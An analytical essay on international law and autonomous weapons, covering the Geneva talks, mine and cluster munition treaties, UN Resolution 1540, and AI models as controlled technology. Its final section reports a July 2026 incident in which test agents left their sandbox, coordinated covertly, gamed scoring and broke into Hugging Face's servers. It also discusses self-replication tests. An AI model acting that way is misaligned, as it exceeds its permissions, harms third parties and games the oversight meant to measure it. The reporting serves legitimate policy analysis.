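The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. It had also opposed a legal requirement of "meaningful human control", arguing that states understand the phrase differently. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a preparatory meeting in September at which the Russian delegate said there was no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. The delegate accepted that humans should control the weapons but wanted each state to decide how. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) lists Israel with the United States and Russia among the opponents of a stronger deal.

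These arguments have some merit. More accurate weapons could spare civilians, and an army that launches an autonomous weapon must already obey the rules on distinction and proportionality. But those rules do not specify how much a commander must know about each target before launching a thousand drones at once. That question would remain open if each state chose its own form of control.

Liu had predicted such an outcome in August. If the Geneva talks collapsed, supporters of a treaty could move to a forum where a majority decides, and opponents would lose their veto. Opponents therefore had a reason to accept more work in Geneva short of treaty negotiations. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement", while the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer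 robots agree to more talks* (2026). Both descriptions are reasonable, because the members had never before agreed to draft an instrument and any one of them can still prevent it from becoming law.

Campaigners have counted support in different ways. Automated Decision Research counted 130 states that had at some point expressed general support for a binding instrument, and 76 that wanted to begin negotiations using the experts' text. Midway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a third count, which Jurist describes as covering states "supporting or open to" such an instrument. Support was lower among the 26 states most active at the experts' March session. Automated Decision Research found that 13 of them supported a binding instrument, 8 did not and 5 had taken no position.

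Support was wider in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, where 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in autumn 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The committee's first such resolution, in 2023, received 164 votes, so the number in favour has hardly changed in three years. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution called on the CCW's members to complete the experts' text "with a view to future negotiation", and the 2023 and 2026 votes were not for a ban either.

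### Limits on the scale of an attack

The December 2025 draft says that states should ensure that users can anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by restricting "the scale of the operation". It calls for limits on the types of targets, the duration, the geographical area, and the number of engagements (attacks on a target) that the weapons can carry out autonomously. Another clause calls for keeping the weapons within a defined perimeter.

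The experts' 2023 report already said that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. Just Security reports that the group had also reached consensus on limiting the number of engagements as a non-binding measure. The ICRC has recommended limits on duration, area and scale of use since 2021. Human Rights Watch does not list these limits among the provisions cut from the final report in September, which suggests that they survived, though they would still be recommendations.

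A limit on engagements restores some of the need for human attention that autonomy removes. Suppose that an operator must make a new decision after every ten engagements and that each decision takes a minute. In an hour, the operator could launch 600 drones:

60 decisions × 10 drones × 10% that hit × 1 death per hit = 60 deaths

In the earlier calculation, which used the same hit rate, one operator killed 1,000 people with a swarm of 10,000 drones. Under this rule, launching all 10,000 would take almost 17 hours, during which people could take shelter and defenders could find the launch site. The rule would work even if each drone were very cheap, because it limits how many drones a person can use at once.

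The other limits would help in different circumstances. A limit on duration would do little about small quadcopters, whose batteries last less than half an hour, but could matter a great deal for an underwater weapon that waits for weeks. A limit on area restricts how many people are within reach, but one square kilometre of a dense city can still contain thousands, so this limit would work best together with one on target types.

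The draft gives no numbers and doesn't make clear what a state should count. An attack drone that explodes on impact carries out one engagement. If the limit applies to each drone separately, a swarm of a million could comply with it. The phrase "the scale of the operation" supports counting the whole swarm, but a state could then call one attack several operations. The 1948 definition has the same problem.

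Outsiders would also find it hard to check compliance. The number of engagements allowed would be a software setting that an army could change on the day of an attack. A law-abiding army might still follow the limits because its commanders could be punished afterwards, just as armies follow many other rules that nobody can inspect in advance. An army that intended to massacre civilians would already be breaking the law and would probably ignore the limits too.

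Limiting use has the great advantage of letting states keep autonomous weapons that serve lawful purposes. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. A ban on possessing any autonomous weapons would take these guns away, while a limit on targets would let them fire at missiles but not at people. The law on weapons of mass destruction hardly allows for this distinction, because the biological and chemical weapons conventions ban the weapons themselves.

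### What the mine and cluster munition treaties achieved

States have banned two kinds of cheap weapons that kill through their numbers, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, but did not call either one a weapon of mass destruction. A simple anti-personnel mine, which explodes when a person steps on it, can cost as little as $3. A cluster munition scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets, and those that fail to explode remain dangerous for years.

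Both bans came after the CCW had failed to agree on one. Its members tightened their rules on mines in 1996 but would not ban them, so Canada invited willing governments to write a separate treaty. Liu notes that these governments could decide by a two-thirds majority and finished in 14 months. In 2006 a CCW review conference refused to start negotiations on a cluster munitions treaty, and Norway led a similar process that produced a ban in 2008.

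| | Anti-personnel mines (1997) | Cluster munitions (2008) |
|---|---|---|
| Members | About 160 | About 110 |
| Stocks that members have destroyed | More than 55 million mines | About 1.5 million munitions, holding 179 million bomblets |
| Major military powers outside | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel | The same six, and Ukraine |
| States that have left | Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland | Lithuania |

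Both treaties ban production, stockpiling and transfer as well as use, and the mine treaty reduced the number of producers. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, and about a dozen still do or reserve the right to. The Landmine Monitor, which campaigners publish each year, recorded about 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants in 1999 and about 3,500 in 2013. The number had risen above 6,000 by 2024, largely because of newer wars. Demining and the end of older wars, as well as the treaty, contributed to the earlier fall.

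The cluster munition treaty is especially relevant to swarms because its definition depends partly on the number of bomblets. It exempts a munition with fewer than ten bomblets if each weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and has electronic systems to destroy and deactivate itself. The drafters thus required both a small number and accurate targeting as safeguards. A similar rule for drones could exclude small groups with good sensors but cover a swarm of thousands, however accurate its targeting. Manufacturers could evade that rule more easily than the one for bomblets, though, because drones can join a swarm by radio, while a shell holds a fixed number of bomblets.

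States outside the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions have continued to use and supply these weapons. Russia has used both in Ukraine. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024, although Ukraine was a party to the mine treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States, Russia and China would leave out much of the world's capacity to make them, but it could still restrict exports and production elsewhere.

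The recent withdrawals show how security fears can weaken a ban. Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty in March 2025. Five countries that border Russia (Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia, Finland and Poland) then left the mine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. They cited the threat from Russia, which had never joined. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations under the mine treaty, but the treaty has no provision for suspension, and if a country is at war, as Ukraine is, its withdrawal takes effect only after the war ends. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in, and most other members have shown no sign of leaving.

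None of the five states left the chemical or biological weapons conventions. Military demand explains this better than the WMD label does, though someone who favours the label could take it as evidence that bans on weapons of mass destruction are stronger. Generals on Russia's border wanted mines because mines slow an invading army, and few thought they needed nerve gas. North Korea did want nuclear weapons, and it announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003. Demand for drones is now very high, so a total ban on autonomous drones would probably face the same pressure from the start, while limits on how armies use them would require governments to give up less.

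### Armed groups and possession

The Geneva talks offer much less protection against armed groups that acquire autonomous weapons. The December 2025 draft would require states to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. It allowed exceptions for training and countermeasures, "only in the minimum quantity necessary". This rule was the closest the draft came to the possession bans in the biological and chemical conventions.

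In the last week of talks, the chair removed a paragraph that appears to be this one. He told delegates that some objected to "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. Austria regretted losing a paragraph that covered manufacturing, and Armenia wanted the text to address the risk that buyers would divert autonomous weapons to others. The chair said future negotiations could return to the deleted rule. Even if they did, the rule would not cover most drones, because an army can use almost any drone lawfully against some target.

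A 2001 amendment extended the CCW to civil wars, where it binds every party to the conflict, including armed groups, in states that have accepted the amendment. A new protocol could therefore limit how armed groups use autonomous drones, but only in countries that accept it. It would not bind Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, for example, because Sudan signed the CCW but never ratified it. The protocol would also not normally cover a terrorist attack in a country at peace, or the collection of drones in the months before an attack. Under the December draft, states would also have to suppress violations of the laws of war by people under their jurisdiction, a much narrower duty than the one in Resolution 1540 to keep NBC weapons from non-State actors.

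A separate treaty could do more to restrain private people. The mine treaty requires its members to make it a crime for anyone on their territory to make or keep anti-personnel mines. It has also made factory-made mines harder to buy, which supports Russell's argument that a treaty can keep large quantities of a weapon off the market. Armed groups responded by making their own, and in several recent years these improvised mines caused more recorded casualties than factory-made ones. Switching to home-made weapons would be easier with drones, because ordinary shops sell the aircraft, cameras and chips, and the autonomy is software that a group could copy.

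## Security Council Resolution 1540 as it stands

The Geneva talks would do little to stop armed groups from collecting autonomous weapons. The UN Security Council dealt with the same problem for nuclear, biological and chemical (NBC) weapons on 28 April 2004, when it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to keep those weapons from non-State actors. The resolution already covers a few uses of AI, such as a self-flying drone built to spray nerve gas. It does not cover drones that carry explosives, no matter how many one person can launch.

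### Why the Council acted in 2004

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments feared that terrorists would get hold of a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon. In 2003 President George W. Bush told the General Assembly that the United States would ask the Security Council to make it a crime for non-State actors to spread such weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. An American draft circulated among the five permanent members from December that year.

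A second worry was private trade. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* describes how manufacturers, shippers and brokers had increasingly been selling weapons technology to states that wanted it. In February 2004 A. Q. Khan, who had helped build Pakistan's atomic bomb, confessed on television to running a network that supplied other countries' nuclear programmes. His confession came too late to have prompted Bush's proposal, but it gave the negotiators a vivid example during their talks.

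Existing treaties were a poor defence against either danger because they bind states, and only the states that join. Pakistan had never joined the NPT, and the treaty did not require its members to punish a private businessman for selling centrifuge parts. The biological and chemical conventions require members to stop people on their territory from making the weapons, but states outside them had no such duty. The United States had started the Proliferation Security Initiative in 2003, whose members stop suspicious shipments, but it was voluntary and open only to invited states.

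Early drafts of the resolution came close to making that initiative compulsory. One draft, quoted by the Acronym Institute, called on all states to prevent "and if necessary interdict" shipments that would contribute to proliferation. The final version calls only for "cooperative action" against trafficking, in line with international law, so it does not give navies a new right to stop other countries' ships.

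The resolution binds every UN member because the Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to peace. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004) explain in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* that the Council could impose binding rules because it first declared the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons to be such a threat. Under the Charter, these rules override a state's other international obligations. A government cannot escape them by declining to ratify or by withdrawing, as North Korea did from the NPT.

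### What states must do

The binding duties are in the first three operative paragraphs of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, each of which begins with "Decides". Most of the later paragraphs only "call upon" states to act, which is a request.

**Paragraph 1** bars governments from giving any form of support to a non-State actor that attempts to develop, make, acquire, possess, transport, transfer or use NBC weapons or their means of delivery. A government that lent a laboratory to a group trying to make nerve gas would break this rule even if the group never made any.

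**Paragraph 2** requires every state to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-State actors from doing any of those seven things. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, assistance and financing. The phrase "in particular for terrorist purposes" makes terrorism the main concern but does not limit the duty to terrorists, so the laws must also cover a smuggler who sells sarin for profit.

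The ban on making and possessing the weapons lets police act before an attack. Japan had no specific law against making sarin until April 1995, a month after the cult Aum Shinrikyo released it on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people.

**Paragraph 3** requires controls on the weapons, their means of delivery and "related materials", meaning the goods and technology that go into them. A state must:

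- account for these items and secure them during production, use, storage and transport;
- protect them physically;
- police its borders and act against illegal trafficking and brokering;
- control exports and goods passing through its territory, including the financing and transport of such trade, check who the final users are, and punish violations.

Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst point out that a state must apply the controls to its own stocks and industry as well as to terrorists and smugglers, which takes the resolution beyond counter-terrorism. A government that is allowed nuclear weapons must still keep track of them and keep them secure.

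All three paragraphs cover only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They leave out radiological weapons, which the 1948 definition includes, and have no clause on future weapons. The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" appears only once in the resolution, in the preamble, which recalls an earlier Council statement. This matters for proposals like Kallenborn's because, if the General Assembly declared that autonomous swarms meet the 1948 definition, states would have no new duties under Resolution 1540. The Council itself would have to change the resolution's list of weapons.

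### What the definitions turn on

The resolution defines three terms in a footnote, which is unusual for a Security Council decision. Negotiators argued over how to word the definitions and where to put them.

A **non-State actor** is any "individual or entity" that lacks a state's lawful authority for an activity that the resolution covers. The definition is not limited to terrorists. An ordinary chemical company is a non-State actor if it ships chemical weapons without its government's permission, and so is an officer who steals a shell from an army depot. Neither would be a non-State actor while carrying out a lawful order to destroy old stocks.

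An AI agent that acted against its operator's wishes would be hard to classify as a non-State actor, which the resolution defines as an "individual or entity" acting without a State's lawful authority. The agent is not an individual, and lawyers normally use "entity" for organisations such as companies. A court would probably look for a responsible person, but might not find one who had intended any crime.

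**Means of delivery** are "missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems" that can deliver NBC weapons and "are specially designed for such use". A crewed aircraft spraying anthrax is therefore not a means of delivery, although the anthrax is still a biological weapon. Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, asked whether these were the only ways to deliver such weapons and who would judge what a system had been designed for.

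Earlier drafts defined means of delivery as systems *intended* for delivering NBC weapons. The final text says "specially designed", which is considerably narrower. If a group buys an ordinary farm drone to spread a germ, the drone is intended for that use but was not designed for it. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst think the final wording also includes systems modified for the purpose, so the drone would become a means of delivery once the group had fitted a special nozzle. They explain that the narrower phrase protects legitimate trade in missiles and drones.

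**Related materials** are "materials, equipment and technology" that are covered by relevant treaties and arrangements or appear on a national control list, and that "could be used" to design, develop, produce or use NBC weapons or their means of delivery. The designer's purpose is irrelevant, so the definition includes dual-use goods, such as corrosion-resistant vessels that can hold either pesticide ingredients or nerve agent.

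The control lists come mostly from groups of exporting countries. The Missile Technology Control Regime lists missiles, drones and their parts, and the Australia Group lists chemical and biological equipment. Neither had more than about 40 members in 2004. Pakistan objected that states outside these "closed regimes" could not be made to accept their lists. In paragraph 6 of the resolution, the Security Council calls national control lists useful and asks states to develop them "when necessary", but does not prescribe what goes on them.

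### The same drone with different payloads

Autonomy is already one criterion in the missile regime's list. The list includes drones that can fly autonomously, or beyond the operator's sight, and that have a sprayer holding more than 20 litres. Many large farm drones have sprayers bigger than this. The table applies the definitions to these and other cases.

| Item | Status under Resolution 1540 | Reason |
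|---|---|---|
| Drone built or modified to spray sarin | Means of delivery | Somebody designed it to deliver a chemical weapon |
| Same drone model fitted with an explosive charge | Not a means of delivery | Explosives are not an NBC weapon |
| Unmodified farm drone with a 40-litre tank | Related material where the state's control list includes it | It could spread a chemical or biological agent, but its maker designed it for crops |
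| Swarm of 10,000 autonomous drones with explosives | Not a means of delivery | Neither the number of drones nor their autonomy changes the payload |
| AI agent that shuts down a power grid | Not covered | It neither is nor delivers an NBC weapon |

The difference in payload can lead to odd results. A single drone specially designed to deliver a few grams of nerve agent falls under all three paragraphs, including the duty to criminalise possession. A private group that collected 10,000 drones armed with explosives could kill far more people, yet Resolution 1540 would not require any state to stop it. Most countries restrict explosives under other laws, but a state that failed to enforce those laws would not breach the resolution.

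If a long-range drone is on a control list because it could carry an NBC weapon, it might still count as related material even when it carries explosives, and export controls would then apply to it. Small quadcopters like those Russia and Ukraine use by the million generally have too short a range to be on the missile regime's list.

### Punzi and Nicolini on autonomous systems

Two scholars disagree about whether the resolution already applies to AI. Clara Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, argues that autonomous AI systems designed to deliver weapons of mass destruction can be means of delivery, in which case all the resolution's provisions would apply to them. Beatrice Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, holds that the wording does not cover AI, software, autonomous systems or any other digital technology, and concludes that the resolution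 as it stands is "structurally incapable of addressing AI-enabled weapons". Both scholars want the resolution broadened or supplemented.

The resolution's wording supports Punzi on drones that deliver NBC weapons. "Other unmanned systems" is general, and a drone that steers itself is as unmanned as one with a pilot on the ground. The resolution never mentions AI or autonomy, as Nicolini says, but it does not mention quadcopters or cruise missiles either, and a cruise missile designed for a nuclear warhead is clearly a means of delivery. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst took the definition to include unmanned drones in 2004, long before the present interest in AI.

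Punzi's condition that the system be autonomous is unnecessary, though, because the definition covers a drone that a person flies by remote control on the same terms. Autonomy neither brings a system under the definition nor excludes it, so the definition covers some AI systems even though it is not specific to AI.

It is less clear whether software alone can be a means of delivery. A targeting program on a laptop cannot carry anything, so it seems more natural to treat the drone and its software together as the system. A guidance program sold separately might instead count as related material if a control list included it.

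The disagreement arises partly because the two sides are discussing different weapons. Nicolini sets aside the use of AI to improve NBC weapons and studies AI as a danger of its own. The study's definition of an AI-enabled weapon includes autonomous drones, hacking tools and battlefield management systems. Nicolini is right that Resolution 1540 does not cover most of these. The Kargu-2 quadcopter used in Libya, where Nicolini's case study is set, carried conventional explosives, so it fell outside the resolution whether a person or its software chose the target.

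Resolution 1540 does cover some digital technology, because its definition of related materials includes "technology" and the control lists include software. In 2021, for example, the United States followed the Australia Group in restricting exports of certain software for DNA synthesisers that can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. Paragraph 3 already requires a state that has such software on its list to control it.

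Punzi makes the opposite mistake in saying that dual-use technologies "seem to be excluded" from the resolution because its provisions concern items with the specific purpose of spreading weapons of mass destruction. The resolution requires that purpose for means of delivery, but it defines related materials by what they could be used for. Its wording leaves little room for doubt that dual-use goods are included, as Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst expressly say.

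### A model that helps design a pathogen

General-purpose AI models raise a harder question than drones, because the same model might help someone design a vaccine or make a pathogen more dangerous. Punzi reports that in late 2023 OpenAI rated the risk of its models helping people create weapons of mass destruction as low, meaning they helped about as much as a search engine would. That rating is out of date, because in July 2025 OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, as a precaution.

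A model that gives real help in designing a pathogen could be related material under the resolution if a state put it on a control list, though it is not itself a biological weapon. The word "technology" is broad enough to include a file of model weights, since the resolution does not limit technology to physical things. Such a model also "could be used" for designing a biological weapon. The remaining condition is the listing, which each state decides for itself.

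The wording therefore supports a weaker yes than it may appear to. Listing the model would bring it under paragraph 3, so the state would have to secure the weights and control their export. Paragraph 2 would not apply, because it requires a ban on possessing the weapons and their means of delivery, but not related materials. Companies could keep developing the model and selling access to it, as chemical firms still sell dual-use chemicals.

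One country's listing would also do little elsewhere. The definition of related materials refers to "national control lists" without specifying whose, but the more plausible reading is that each state must control what is on its own list and what it has accepted through treaties or arrangements. Paragraph 6 leaves each state to develop its own list, so a government that did not want to restrict its AI companies could leave models off. Someone could argue instead that an item on any state's list becomes related material for all of them, but that would let a single government write export law for the other 192, and Pakistan's objection shows how states would receive the idea.

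A state's duty to punish people who misuse a model does not depend on any control list. Paragraph 2 already requires states to prohibit attempts to make a biological weapon, whatever tools the person uses. A developer who knowingly helps is assisting in the attempt. A developer who releases a capable model without knowing what particular users will do with it would be much harder to prosecute under ordinary rules on complicity. A control list would be most useful in that case.

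### Technology in later resolutions and debates

The Council has returned to the resolution several times since 2004 and now mentions technology more often. The preamble of Resolution 1810, adopted in 2008, referred to the need to control intangible transfers of technology, such as a design sent by email. Resolution 2325 of 2016, also adopted unanimously, called for stronger national controls "in the face [of] rapid technological advances", in the words of the United Nations (2016) press release. The resolution asked states to take advances in science and technology into account when carrying out Resolution 1540, and asked the committee that monitors Resolution 1540 to take note of how non-State actors might exploit those advances.

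Resolution 2663 of November 2022 has similar paragraphs. According to the United Nations meeting record, Ireland's representative said after the vote that advances in science and commerce were changing the risks. These passages concern science and technology in general, although Punzi treats them as recognizing the dangers of AI. They also leave the 2004 definitions unchanged, so they encourage states to update their control lists without requiring them to add anything in particular.

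The Council has discussed AI more directly in separate debates. At its first meeting on the subject, in July 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres expressed alarm about AI's interaction with nuclear weapons, biotechnology and robotics. According to Nicolini's summary, Guterres reported to the General Assembly in 2025 that AI must not help anyone develop biological or chemical weapons and that existing non-proliferation duties still apply.

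Security Council members are far from agreeing on rules for AI. At a Council debate on AI in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. The United States can veto any amendment to Resolution 1540. But Kratsios was speaking about AI governance in general, and a government could hold that view while still supporting controls on AI assistance with biological weapons.

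### The 1540 Committee and its record

A committee of all 15 Council members monitors the resolution. The Council set it up for two years and has repeatedly extended its mandate. Resolution 2663, adopted on 30 November 2022 (UN Security Council, *Resolution 2663 (2022)*), extended the mandate to 30 November 2032. The vote was unanimous, but Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2022) describes the negotiations as difficult. Mexico, which chaired the committee, had circulated its first draft only 16 days before the vote.

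The next full review of how states are carrying out the resolution is due before December 2027, and another must follow before the mandate ends. The 2027 review would be the obvious occasion to discuss AI, though only the Council can make any changes it recommends.

The committee has few powers. UNODA's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* describes its task as reporting to the Council, and in practice it mostly matches states that need help with states that offer it. A group of experts has formally supported the committee since 2011. According to the Stimson Center, these experts may not approach a government unless asked, unlike those attached to other Council committees. They also may not tell individual states which gaps to close first, and the committee has no common method for judging which gaps are most dangerous. In 2011 the Council asked the committee to consider producing a technical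 guide to the resolution, but the guide never appeared.

The committee's most recent review, completed in late 2022, put global implementation at 56 percent, about 6 percent more than in 2016. According to the Stimson Center (2024), the committee keeps a matrix for each country, with a field for each measure the resolution calls for, and divides the number of filled fields by the total. A law that is regularly enforced counts the same as one that has never been used. The figure therefore measures how much states have reported doing, and the share of duties they carry out well is probably lower.

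Other figures suggest limited attention. The Stimson Center counted 47 states, about a quarter of the UN's membership, that had submitted voluntary plans for carrying out the resolution. In 2020, 123 states had an official contact point for the committee. A survey reached 105 of them and received 34 replies. Many respondents had trouble with reporting or were unsure of their role.

Lack of money and staff explains some of the incomplete compliance. At a Council debate in 2007, South Africa, Indonesia, El Salvador, Pakistan and Peru said small states found the reporting difficult. A country with no chemical industry may reasonably put other laws first, although smugglers look for such gaps. Even full compliance would leave some routes for proliferation open. The Stimson Center cites an argument that North Korea exploits the absence of rules for lawyers, accountants and other professionals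 who help arrange trade in dual-use goods.

The slow progress suggests that adding AI to the resolution would be difficult. After 18 years, states had filled in little more than half the fields, even though nearly all of them had already renounced the weapons covered, and those weapons leave physical traces such as chemicals, cultures and centrifuges.

### Did the Council exceed its role?

States normally make international law by negotiating treaties, which bind only those that agree. With Resolution 1540, the Security Council's 15 members made general rules for all states. The Council had done so only once before, in Resolution 1373 of September 2001, which required every state to act against terrorism. Its other decisions under Chapter VII had dealt with particular conflicts or conduct, such as an invasion or the war crimes in Rwanda.

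India made the objection most clearly at an open debate on 22 April 2004, where more than 30 states outside the Council spoke. It complained that the Council was taking on "new and wider powers of legislation on behalf of the international community" and could upset the balance between the Council and the General Assembly. Since the Council would both define the rules and monitor compliance, India asked, "who will monitor the monitors?" Some speakers wanted all UN members to negotiate a treaty instead.

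Others thought the rules were one-sided. The five permanent members all have nuclear weapons and can veto any Council decision, yet the resolution mentions disarmament only in its preamble, and that mention was added only after consultations on an earlier draft. Norway said destroying stockpiles was the best guarantee that weapons would not fall into the wrong hands. Pakistan feared that the reference to Chapter VII could be used to justify military force. Britain and the United States answered that the resolution was not about enforcement, and Britain added that any enforcement would need a new Council decision.

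Supporters of the resolution replied that a treaty could take years to negotiate and that the danger was too urgent to wait. The states most useful to smugglers could also have stayed out of a treaty, which was the weakness the Council was trying to correct. Legally, the Charter lets the Council decide what threatens peace and does not say that a threat must come from one country. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst conclude that any resolution the Council adopts must be treated as valid unless the International Court of Justice rules otherwise.

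The resolution also leaves national parliaments more choice than India's complaint suggests. They write the laws themselves, and paragraphs 2 and 3 require states to take "appropriate" and "effective" measures, terms that governments interpret differently. Paragraph 5 protects states' rights under the three main treaties. This flexibility made the resolution easier to accept, but it is also one reason implementation is uneven.

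Indonesia and Cuba still questioned the Council's role in 2007, but the unanimous votes to renew the committee suggest that most governments have come to accept the resolution. It helped that most states had already promised by treaty not to acquire these weapons, and the Council was extending that promise to private individuals and the few states that had stayed out. No treaty bans autonomous swarms or powerful AI models, so if the Council added them, it would be creating the prohibition itself, and India's objection would be much stronger.

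## The July 2026 break-in by AI agents and laws that define harm by outcome

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke, without being instructed to, into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hundreds of running copies shared the work, but they killed nobody, and the incident falls outside the 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction. California and New York have passed laws that define catastrophic harm by total casualties or dollar losses, so a court doesn't have to decide how many copies make up one weapon. California officials said the break-in was also too minor to fall under the state's law.

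### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI began the test on 8 July by launching tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to break into a piece of practice software alone and without internet access. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later investigated with OpenAI's cooperation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's report did not give a number, but the company confirmed METR's figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

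The damage was modest. OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into one other company's service. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials, brought in outside investigators and informed the police, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

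Hugging Face believed that the agents were after the answers to the test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked. Many had been given tasks that, by mistake, were impossible, and they had already worked out how to produce a passing answer by cheating. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got it. METR understands that OpenAI never built such a check, so the attack was unnecessary even for cheating. METR's account is better supported, because its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. However, they had only six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI tools that they said were often unreliable.

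The agents also organised themselves. While active, one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced to that agent. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others. METR found that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

### What counts as one weapon?

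A lawyer applying the 1948 definition would first have to decide whether the weapon was one agent, the model weights or the whole run.

Assessing each agent separately would understate what the group could do, because the attack depended on agents sharing what they had found.

If each set of model weights counts as a weapon, the break-in involved two, because the agents that took part were built on either GPT-5.6 Sol or an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Weights are practical to control, since no copy can run without them. But they are a poor guide to what happened, because the same weights produced both agents that attacked a company and agents that did not. Only a small minority of the agents that OpenAI launched ever used the message board.

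The whole run matches the harm best, and it resembles a drone swarm under one operator. But it is hard to say which agents were part of it, because OpenAI launched them in several batches and agents with different tasks joined the same projects. Investigators could identify the agents involved in the attack only by reading their messages afterwards, and an inspector who visited on 7 July would have found a routine test.

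The incident does not meet the 1948 definition, whichever unit the lawyer picks, because its effects were far less destructive than those of poison gas or an atomic bomb. Even if the definition covers what a weapon could do, breaking into a company's servers does not show that the agents could have killed hundreds of people. It is also hard to call the agents a weapon when OpenAI was trying to measure their abilities and did not intend to attack anyone.

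### Copies that an operator starts and models that copy themselves

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies that OpenAI had started. OpenAI launched more on 10 and 11 July, and activity fell after many of the runs ended on 12 July. OpenAI's decisions about how many copies to run therefore limited the size of the attack.

Ending a run stopped its agents but did not erase the notes they had left for one another, so a new agent could read what earlier ones had discovered and continue from there. According to OpenAI, agents had been leaving these notes since May, and the internal prototype was trained during that period.

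A model that copied itself to new machines would be harder to limit. It would have to obtain its own weights, find computers powerful enough to run them, install itself and avoid being shut down. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested models on these steps separately in *RepliBench* (2025). Given ten attempts, the best model succeeded more than half the time on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. It struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running reliably.

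The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that success rates on such tests had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. The institute had not seen a model try to copy itself spontaneously, and thought an attempt was unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Models have become much more capable since then, so the best of them would probably succeed on more than 60 percent of the tests today.

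Other results sound more alarming than they are. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai told two open-weight models to copy themselves and gave them access to their own weights and a suitable computer. The researchers reported that the models succeeded in 50 and 90 percent of trials. Copying a file under those conditions is much easier than stealing it from a guarded data centre.

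Self-copying matters to the law because it removes cost as a limit on the number of copies. A model that spread to other people's machines would run at their expense, and the copies would keep running after the operator stopped paying. Computer worms have spread this way for decades. The Morris worm of 1988 infected perhaps a tenth of the computers then on the internet. But worms are tiny programs that run on ordinary computers. A leading AI model could spread to far fewer machines, because it may fill a terabyte and need specialised chips.

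### Should some cyberattacks count as mass destruction?

People were arguing over whether to class cyber weapons as weapons of mass destruction before AI agents could carry out attacks. In a 2018 article in the *Journal of Strategic Security*, "Defining a Class of Cyber Weapons as WMD", Benjamin Hatch proposed the label for one class of cyber weapons, not for hacking tools in general. The argument for doing so is that modern societies depend on computers for electricity, water and medical care. An attack that shut these down for weeks could kill as many people as a chemical weapon, and an international taboo might deter states from launching such an attack.

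Some American officials preferred the broader term "weapons of mass effect". In 2006, an advisory council to the Department of Homeland Security used it in a report on keeping such weapons out of the country. The term emphasizes consequences such as panic and economic loss, so it suits cyberattacks better than "weapons of mass destruction" does.

The main objection is that disrupting a system is different from destroying it. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours, whereas a bombed power station takes months or years to rebuild. The political scientist Thomas Rid argued in "Cyber War Will Not Take Place" (2012) that no cyberattack had killed anyone, and that most were better described as sabotage, spying or subversion than as war.

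The record since then is less clear. A criminal cyberattack on a London blood-testing company in 2024 delayed results at several hospitals, and one hospital later said that a long wait for a result had contributed to a patient's death. Cyberattacks can also destroy equipment, as when the Stuxnet program wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009. Neither case comes close to mass destruction, but they show that the difference between cyberattacks and ordinary weapons lies in how much harm they cause and how directly they cause it.

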